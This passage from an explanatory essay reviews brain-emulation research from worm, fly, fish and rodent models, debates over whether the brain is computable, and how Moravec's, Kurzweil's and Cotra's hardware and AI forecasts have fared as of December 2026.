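An ordinary computer can run these models, so computing power isn't the obstacle. Some of the difficulty is biological. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which no existing simulation includes, and signals between its neurons often differ from what the wiring predicts. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ from one worm to another. Lack of effort is also part of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and no laboratory has set out to collect everything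 a worm model needs. Forty years without success is therefore weaker evidence of a deep obstacle than it sounds.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has provided the best evidence that wiring can predict what neurons do. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

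Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a model of more than 127,000 neurons. Every neuron is a point that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold, and all of them have the same electrical properties. The effect of one neuron on another is simply:

effect of neuron j on neuron i = W × (+1 or −1) × number of synapses from j to i

The sign depends on which neurotransmitter neuron j probably releases. W is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

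The group then activated and silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 cases. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

This is a success for simple models of neurons and supports scale separation. The model has no dendrites, gap junctions or glia, and treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory transmitter. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which are well-studied reactions to particular stimuli, and the researchers had used the feeding circuit to set W. The model's neurons are also silent unless stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. Neuromodulators help make a hungry fly react differently to food than a full one does, and nothing in the model does this.

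Mineault (2026) suggests in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the fly may be an unusually easy case because fly brains are much alike and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A map that records only the number of synapses between two neurons would miss more of what matters in a brain where experience has changed the strength of each synapse.

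Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. This part consists of repeating columns of similar cells, so they reconstructed a small area and copied the pattern across 721 columns, for a total of about 45,000 neurons. All cells of one type shared the same properties. Kurzweil's point about repetition holds here, because treating cells of a type as identical worked well.

The wiring diagram did not supply those properties, so the group found them by training the network to detect movement in scenes from an animated film. Cells in the trained model then responded to light, darkness and direction much as the same cells do in flies, although the researchers had not fitted the model to recordings of those cells. When they gave synapses the wrong signs or altered the wiring, the responses no longer matched. The wiring therefore mattered, but the researchers also had to know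 that this part of the brain detects movement. For most parts of a mammal's brain, nobody could specify the task so precisely.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation was the model Shiu's group had already published, and that Eon had not released the new connection to the body.

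Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how a program connects a brain model to a virtual fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as touching food into currents in the matching sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the brain model, and the program then reads a few chosen output neurons. Two of them control turning, another sets forward speed and another extends the mouthpart.

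The simulated fly walks, eats and grooms itself, but its brain model doesn't control the individual movements of its six legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord (roughly its spinal cord) does much of this, and the 2024 map doesn't include it, so another part of the software has to turn a signal to go faster into steps. The emulation also has the same gaps as Shiu's model. Calling it a copied fly is an exaggeration, but it is useful for finding out which behaviours the wiring can already drive.

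Two maps published in 2026 fill the gap. In June, a team led by researchers at Harvard and Princeton published the connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. The team found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many of the fly's actions, rather than a single command centre in the brain, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September, another team published the connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Researchers can now compare the brains of the two sexes at the level of synapses, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

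Within days, people online had connected the male map to video games and robots. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't cover the whole path from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it had learned a single track, could not play others and hardly used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and such a program can learn to play regardless of the wiring underneath. A simple check would be to scramble the connections and train the program again; if the fly still plays just as well, the connectome contributed nothing.

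### Fish that hold their position

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can record activity across most of the brain at once. Several groups have scanned whole brains in enough detail to see synapses, but people are still correcting the reconstructions.

Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem that help to keep the eyes steady. They built a simple model in which each connection's strength depended on its number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, even though those responses were recorded in 20 other fish.

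Liu and colleagues built simZFish, a simulated fish with a seven-segment body, two cameras for eyes and a small network based on recordings of a visual circuit. Both the simulated fish and a robot version could hold their position in moving water. But in real fish, glia make the animal give up when swimming keeps failing. A model of the visual circuit alone has no glia, so it reproduces the behaviour only under the conditions its designers planned for.

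A fish larva may soon provide a better test. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and are now reconstructing its connectome. Networks trained on the recordings alone predict roughly the next second of activity much better than they predict longer periods. If adding the wiring improves those predictions, researchers will be able to measure how much it contributes.

### Pieces of rodent cortex

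The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The mapped tissue contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, when the consortium was preparing to publish, people had checked just over 1,700 of the axons.

Wang and colleagues built the most successful model to come out of this work without using the map. They trained a deep network on 900 minutes of recordings made while mice watched films. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films, and it could adapt to a new mouse with little extra training. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition it is a simulation, because its internal workings don't have to resemble the cortex's.

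The Allen Institute for Brain Science built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex from measurements of its cells. The model has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. The researchers adjusted its connections to give realistic firing rates, and it made some predictions about the wiring that later experiments confirmed. But another group found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the layers of cortex. To correct it, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

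The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in Switzerland in 2005, had to work without a connectome. Its software placed model neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of rat cortex, connected them wherever their branches came close, then removed most of the connections to match the measured density of synapses. The latest version of the model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its spontaneous activity resembles that of living cortex, and it responds to simulated whisker movements with realistic timing.

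The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method produces a brain that is realistic only "in the statistical sense". Such a brain has the right kinds of cells in the right numbers, but it doesn't contain anything a particular rat has learned. Many combinations of settings can also produce the same overall activity, as Eve Marder's group found with a circuit of three cells, so matching that activity doesn't confirm that the mechanisms are right.

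Markram nevertheless said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with this as a central aim and received about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow goals and its management. The project replaced its leadership and concentrated on brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

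Researchers have since run bigger simulations. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about nine million neurons, each with its own branches. No connectome of a whole mouse cortex exists, so they too had to estimate the wiring. Another Japanese group had already simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-sized cerebellum, at a speed 578 times slower than real time. Such simulations show that computers can handle this many neurons, but they provide very little evidence about whether the result works like a brain.

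### Data is scarcer than computing power

For a mouse brain of 70 million fairly simple model neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a real-time simulation needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern chip is fast enough, though it would take several to provide the memory. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives a figure for people:

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × (86 billion ÷ 70 million) ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

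This is the top of Carlsmith's main range, and existing data centres exceed it. Memory and the links between chips would be harder to provide than processing speed. But Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit, and their figures support this view.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All, in several animals | About half |
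| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned, with corrections under way | About 80 per cent |
| Fruit fly | 160,000, with nerve cord | All | Individual cells in only part of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 per cent, only partly checked | About 1 per cent |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001 per cent | About 100 cells with one probe |

The zebrafish recordings take about one reading a second, far too slow to detect single spikes. In mice, light scatters so much that microscopes can't distinguish cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Researchers will probably never record every cell in a mammalian brain with present methods, so they would have to work out what each neuron does from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how to do this in worms, flies and fish first.

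The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps, mostly because AI now does much of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill more than 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) before compression.

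Even a perfect map of this kind would leave out a lot. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels they contain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models still mostly omit neuromodulation, and they list glia among the features of unknown importance. Their most demanding standard for cell types requires diverse cells, "possibly including non-neuronal cells". None of the worm, fly and fish models described above gives glia any role. Leaving glia out is a reasonable place to start and has worked for some quick reactions, but these models can't show whether glia are needed for behaviour that depends on events in the past minute or day.

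### Would complete data be enough?

In a 2017 paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this on a simulation of a chip that people already understood. The chip, the 6502, dates from the 1970s, has about 3,500 transistors and ran early home computers. Jonas and Kording had its full wiring diagram and could record every transistor while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

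They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some turned out to be essential for only one of the games. These transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from the results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods found patterns in the chip's activity without revealing how it processes information.

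A chip is a poor model of a brain in many ways, and three games are a very small set of behaviours. The study is still a good warning that more recordings won't automatically explain a system, which supports Allen's doubts about understanding the brain by 2045.

The same chip is more encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a brain without understanding it. Enthusiasts had made the simulation by photographing a real 6502 and tracing its connections, and the simulation could run the games. The wiring diagram was enough because every transistor follows a simple, known rule. Neurons come in thousands of types, with rules that depend on their chemistry and their past, and in the fly and worm models those rules have mostly been left out or guessed.

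### What neuroscientists expect

In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. They disagreed about which physical details matter. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to emulate it.

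The survey's median dates for a successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human, but Eon plans to emulate a mouse by 2028. Experts on the brain aren't necessarily good at predicting technology, particularly when AI is already making one of the slowest steps much cheaper. Still, even though most respondents think the information is in the synapses, the median date for a human emulation is eighty years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

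## Is the brain a computer in the sense the argument needs?

Anyone who sets out to emulate a brain assumes that a computer can work out what living tissue will do next. People often argue about this by asking whether the brain "is a computer", but that phrase has at least three meanings:

- Digital design: the brain is built like a digital computer.
- Rule-following: the brain works by applying rules to information.
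- Computability: a computer could work out what a brain would do, closely enough to act as intelligently.

The singularity argument requires only that what the brain does be computable. Forecasters compute what the atmosphere will do, though the atmosphere has no processor and runs no program. Showing that the brain is nothing like a laptop, or even that it follows no program, would therefore not weaken the argument.

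### The brain is not built like a digital computer

A digital computer keeps data and instructions in its memory, sends them to a processor, and times each step with a clock. The brain has no such clock and no separate memory. Billions of neurons work at once, and the synapses that hold what the brain has learned also carry its signals. A neuron's spike either happens or doesn't, which is why McCulloch and Pitts could treat it as a logical statement. But a spike can happen at any moment, and the neuron's voltage varies smoothly between spikes.

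Engineers also design computers to have scale separation. A programmer can write a web browser without knowing how the transistors work, according to an essay in The New Atlantis. But nobody designed the brain that way, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth cites evidence that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. The same spike can therefore be both a signal and part of the cell's upkeep.

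Seth also describes Adrian Thompson's experiments in the 1990s, which used an evolutionary program to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how close their components were to the power supply, and others worked only at a particular room temperature, so a diagram of their logic would not have explained how they worked. Evolution has had far longer to exploit such physical details in brains, which is a reason to doubt that a model can safely ignore them. That could make it hard to estimate the computing power needed to simulate a brain from its neurons and synapses alone. It isn't evidence that the brain can't be simulated, though, because a simulation that included a chip's layout and temperature could still predict what the chip would do.

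### Does the brain follow rules?

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" something when its spikes vary with it. Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this is misleading. Suppose a neuron fires most for vertical lines, but also fires more when the contrast is higher. Twenty spikes might mean a low-contrast vertical line or a high-contrast tilted one. The experimenter can tell which because they chose the contrast, but the rest of the brain has only the spikes.

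Brette also objects that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what it refers to. In *Neural coding* (2019), he adds that putting a reader inside the brain would just leave the reader to be explained. Neurons also affect each other in loops while the animal moves about, which doesn't fit a one-way chain from sender to receiver. Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette misrepresents what researchers claim when they talk about coding. They defend coding as a way to break a system into parts and ask what each part causes, and they consider it an essential tool for building models.

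Brain implants can read a paralysed person's intended movements from spike counts. This shows that the counts are useful to engineers, but not that other neurons use them in the same way, so both sides can be right about these implants.

The psychologist Robert Epstein went much further in "The Empty Brain", a 2016 essay in the magazine *Aeon*. He argued that brains do not process information or store memories at all. When he asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, the drawing was cruder than one made while looking at a bill, so he concluded that the student's brain held no image of it. He also pointed out that a baseball player can catch a ball without calculating its path, by running so that the ball keeps moving steadily across the field of view.

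The drawing shows that memory is not like a photograph, but a brain that stored a rough summary of the bill would produce the same result. The engram experiments count against the stronger claim that the brain doesn't store memories, because destroying particular neurons removed a particular memory. The baseball player's method, "run so that the ball keeps moving steadily", is itself a rule, and an engineer could program a robot to follow it.

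Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that much of this dispute comes from using the word "computer" in two senses. In computer science, they say, a computer is any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program by hand, so on that definition brains are literally computers. Elsewhere the word usually means a device that handles discrete symbols one step at a time, which brains clearly are not.

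Brette (2022) replies in *Brains as Computers* that being able to compute any function "in theory" is not enough, because a computer also needs a way to receive instructions. Someone could in theory assemble a big enough pile of electronic components into a circuit for any function, but that doesn't make the pile a computer. An experimenter might be able to rewire a cat's brain so that it played chess, but the cat cannot program itself to do so. Brette also asks what the brain's program could be. Synaptic weights are the obvious candidate, but a program needs fixed machinery to run on, and almost everything in a brain can change.

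A bigger problem for the singularity argument is that Richards and Lillicrap's definition implies that a brain could do anything a computer can, whereas the argument depends on a computer being able to do anything intelligent that a brain can. A brain might satisfy their definition and still do something that no computer could.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini stands between the two camps and thinks the brain computes, but in a way that is neither digital nor analogue. A digital computer works on strings of separate symbols, and an analogue one on quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltages. Spikes are separate events, but their rate and timing vary smoothly, so they fit neither description. Seth notes that this kind of computation depends more on the material that carries it out than the computation in an artificial neural network does.

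### Calculating what something does without copying how it does it

Even if Brette is right that the brain runs no algorithm, a computer might still be able to calculate what the brain does. Brette gives the example of the planets, which obey laws without following a procedure. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how a neuron's voltage changes, and a program can solve them in small steps, although the neuron itself doesn't take steps.

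A simpler case shows how this works. If a neuron receives no input, any extra voltage V leaks away at a rate proportional to V:

dV/dt = −V ÷ τ

Here τ is a constant that sets how slowly the voltage leaks. A program can replace the smooth change with a series of small jumps:

new V = old V − old V × (step ÷ τ)

Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds and V starts at 10 millivolts. The exact value after 10 milliseconds is 10 ÷ e, or 3.679 millivolts.

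| Length of each step | Calculated voltage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 3.487 mV | 0.192 mV |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 3.660 mV | 0.018 mV |
| 0.01 milliseconds | 3.677 mV | 0.002 mV |

The calculated value is never exactly right, but smaller steps bring it as close to the true value as needed. Physicists use similar methods for diffusing chemicals, electric fields and moving ions, and no known law at work in brain tissue rules them out. A simulation at the finest levels of detail would need an absurd amount of computing, but that doesn't make it impossible in principle.

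Seth objects that there are functions no digital computer can compute. Turing proved, for instance, that no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop. Seth adds that computers can only approximate continuous, random or chaotic processes. He denies that everything a physical system does is strictly computable, but he accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism at least roughly. The singularity argument needs only an approximation good enough to produce intelligent behaviour.

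Noise is a good reason to think that an approximation can be good enough. Heat alone makes the voltage across a cell membrane jitter by about √(k × T ÷ C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it holds per volt. For a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads at body temperature:

√(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ volts

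During a spike, a neuron's voltage changes by about 0.1 volts, roughly 15,000 times the jitter. Fourteen bits are enough to distinguish that many levels, and a standard 32-bit floating-point operation keeps 24 bits of precision. Averaging over time or over many cells can reveal smaller differences, so 14 bits is not a strict limit, but a brain that relied on the fiftieth bit of one neuron's voltage could not work reliably.

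Chaos does little to weaken the case that a computer could simulate a brain. If any small difference in a brain's activity grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit would make a simulation diverge from the original brain within about 0.8 seconds. But heat disturbs the fourth or fifth digit, so two physically identical brains would diverge from each other in about a quarter of a second. A simulation therefore only has to produce a sentence that the person might well have said, not the exact one they would have said.

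Timing is a more practical difficulty. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, performs steps in a fixed order, but the steps have no set duration. A program can track simulated time as a number, but to drive a car it would also have to run fast enough to brake when a person would.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument against computability starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any set of mechanical rules for proving statements about whole numbers. If the rules are powerful enough for basic arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement they can't prove. Gödel showed how to construct one, which in effect means "these rules cannot prove this statement". Penrose argues from this as follows:

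1. Suppose some set of rules, F, captures everything a human mathematician can establish.
2. If F is consistent (free of contradictions), its Gödel statement is true but F cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that the statement is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F can't, and F does not capture human ability after all.

The standard reply is that the mathematician cannot be sure of step 3. Gödel's method shows only that the statement is true if F is consistent, and F can also prove that conditional. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Rules that described a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell whether they were consistent just by looking. Mathematicians have been wrong about far simpler rules. Gottlob Frege thought his principles of arithmetic were sound until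 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should consider what they could establish in principle. That makes it an argument about an ideal mathematician who eventually corrects every mistake. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a computer that matches real mathematicians, because such a computer could make mistakes as they do.

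### Quantum effects

If human understanding isn't computable, some process in the brain must not be computable either. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that this process happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. They suggest that proteins in the microtubules enter superpositions, meaning quantum combinations of several states at once. In their proposal, an effect of gravity then makes the superpositions collapse, and this collapse is the non-computable process.

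Contact with the surroundings destroys quantum superpositions, a process called decoherence, which is fast in a warm, crowded place like the brain. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long superpositions would last there. For a neuron to be both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would have to be on both sides of its membrane at once. Collisions with other ions and water molecules would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire. For microtubules he found 10⁻¹³ seconds, still millions of times shorter than the time a signal would take to cross even a short microtubule. He concluded that classical models are adequate, and that a random number generator can stand in for any remaining quantum randomness.

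Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree with Tegmark about neurons but say he analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In their theory, atomic nuclei shift by only about their own width, which is about ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they estimate that the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They think ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules might extend that to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second, which would be long enough to affect neurons. But they have not measured these protective effects in a working brain.

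Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, find Penrose and Hameroff's theory incompatible with decoherence but do not think Tegmark ruled out every quantum theory of the brain. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark that borrows his title, defends a theory that doesn't treat the brain as a quantum computer and in which decoherence is helpful.

Even long-lived superpositions would not show that the brain does something uncomputable. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary one couldn't compute eventually. If the brain were a quantum computer, the estimates of the hardware needed could be far too low. Penrose's argument requires the collapse itself to follow no algorithm, and no established physical theory implies that. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose were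 right, engineers could build machines that use the same process.

### Nicolelis and Cicurel

In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue, without relying on quantum effects, that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. They say that spikes running through loops of nerve fibres create electromagnetic fields, which in turn affect the neurons. Because the continuous fields and discrete spikes constantly change each other, Nicolelis and Cicurel conclude that no algorithm can capture the whole system. They add that a brain keeps altering its own structure and is the product of an evolutionary history that nobody can rerun.

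Weak electric fields shift the timing of spikes in slices of rat cortex, so a model may need to include them. But a program can calculate a field from the currents that create it, then calculate its effect on each neuron, and repeat this for each small step in time. Engineers use the same kind of method to steer space probes, although no general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract each other. A program can also update its model of the wiring as it runs. The brain's evolutionary history makes its design hard to discover, but a simulation can start from the brain as it is now, just as a weather forecast starts from current conditions.

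### Consciousness and uploading

In his best-known argument, published in 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man matches shapes according to the rules and passes out answers that convince them he understands. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise run a program that seems to understand without understanding anything. Critics reply that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and room does. The New Atlantis points out that neither side proves its case, and that showing one program lacks understanding would not show that every program lacks it.

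Searle assumes that the room gives good answers. His example therefore suggests that a machine's ability might not involve a mind, but it gives no reason to think that the machine would be less able than a person.

He also distinguished simulating something from duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated brain might likewise have no experiences. The LessWrong discussion headed *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* includes the counterexample that a simulated calculator really does add. The distinction therefore matters only if the thing simulated is more like rain than arithmetic. Solving a problem is like arithmetic, because a correct answer from a simulation is still correct. Nobody has shown whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic.

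The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness is like rain, in that simulating it on a computer would not be enough to produce it. He argues that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, chiefly to keep the body alive. In his view, experience grows out of this self-regulation, which extends down to the metabolism of single cells. Cells continually rebuild themselves, which computers don't do. Seth doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, but he thinks it may require a machine that is in some sense alive.

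Seth also criticises a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be odd if their experience faded, and this seems to show that silicon can support consciousness. He doubts that such chips are possible. Nitric oxide, for example, passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. This weakens the thought experiment, but a machine that only has to do a person's job doesn't need parts that fit into a living brain.

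Published replies mostly question whether Seth has found the right property of living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological account of consciousness but thinks basing it on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life, in which case a lifeless machine might have them too. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it is often unclear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters.

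If Seth is right, an uploaded copy of a person would not be conscious, even if it talked, worked and remembered like the original. Uploading would then fail in the way that matters most to that person. The copy could still design a better computer, so an intelligence explosion would not depend on whether the copy is conscious.

Seth suggests that computers might also be unable to achieve some forms of intelligence, if these rely on biological processes that no simulation reproduces well enough. This would contradict computability, but he presents it as a possibility and names no task that people can do but a computer could not.

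### Where glia fit in

Calcium in an astrocyte rises and falls gradually, and the chemicals the astrocyte releases drift through the fluid between cells. This is further evidence that the brain is not built like a digital computer. Whether this process counts as following rules depends on how rule-following is defined. The glia that make a zebrafish give up combine many failed swims into one quantity, which looks like computing, but someone with Brette's view could say that the calcium only builds up and leaks away.

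Either way, a program can calculate the level in the bucket and track the drifting chemicals. A glial process would count against computability only if it affected behaviour in a way that no algorithm could approximate, and none of the experiments on astrocytes has found such a process.

If Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive, glia could matter more to it, since they do much to keep the brain alive. But adding glia to an emulation would not meet his objection, because simulated glia would not be alive either.

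## How have the brain-based forecasts fared as AI advanced?

As of December 2026, most of the dates that Moravec and Kurzweil gave for hardware have passed, but their dates for human-level ability have not. AI has advanced rapidly even though neuroscientists are nowhere near copying a human brain.

### Scoring Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. His late-1970s forecast for supercomputers came true roughly on time in 1996, when Intel's ASCI Red passed 10¹² operations per second. By 2020, on Open Philanthropy's figures, a V100 chip costing about $10,000 performed ten times as many operations per second as he had forecast in 1988 for that price. His later target was 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 at $1,599, roughly meets that target with about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, though the price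 excludes the rest of the computer.

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain, by 2020 or 2023. The graphics card provides about 10¹⁴ per $1,000, which is 200 times less. But he overestimated the brain's computation as well as the pace of hardware progress, and the two errors roughly cancel. With a realistic firing rate, his estimate for the brain would have been at most 10¹⁴, and his date would have been about right.

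| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Correct, and early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Roughly correct |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by 2020 or 2023 | About 200 times too high |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level ability by 2029 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level ability by about 2050 | Not yet due |
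| Kurzweil, 2001 | Software largely from scans of the brain | Wrong so far |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast no longer looks far-fetched. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI systems can also work alone for longer. Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said they were about to manage tasks that take a person a day. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

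AI systems are much worse at physical work. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. This fits Moravec's picture of AI progress as a rising flood that covers theorem-proving long before hand-eye coordination. But he also put social interaction on the peaks, and machines learned to hold a conversation well before they could fold a shirt.

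Kurzweil's expectations about neuroscience have fared worst. Scans have not yet led to a working emulation of even a worm. Bostrom's guess that neuroscientists would know the brain's learning rules well enough by 2012 was also wrong.

Engineers build today's AI another way. They start with a network of simple units with random weights, train it to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further on tasks where a person or a program can grade the answers. The units descend from the idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts, so neuroscience did contribute to the design. But the units have no dendrites, ion channels or glia, and their weights come from training data, not from measurements of a brain.

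### Using the brain to estimate training

Training a human-level system would take far more computation than running one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model with the methods of the time. A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

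Her simplest sum treats growing up as a training run. She took Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra doubted that engineers could match this, because AI systems needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge that a machine would have to learn. She therefore guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that training would take about 1,000 times the lifetime figure. Even then she gave the approach little weight, because if it were right, companies could probably have trained transformative AI already for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had.

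She put most weight on a different calculation, which starts from a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters. The total depends heavily on what she called the horizon length, meaning how long the system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. In a simplified version with one training example per parameter:

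One-second horizon: 10¹⁶ × 1 × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

One-year horizon: 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP

Learning to produce grammatical sentences needs only a short horizon because each word provides feedback, while learning to run a company might need a horizon of years. Cotra called the length of the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* summarises all of Ajeya Cotra's "anchors" and the weight she gave each. Those weights total 90 per cent, and she kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

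| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

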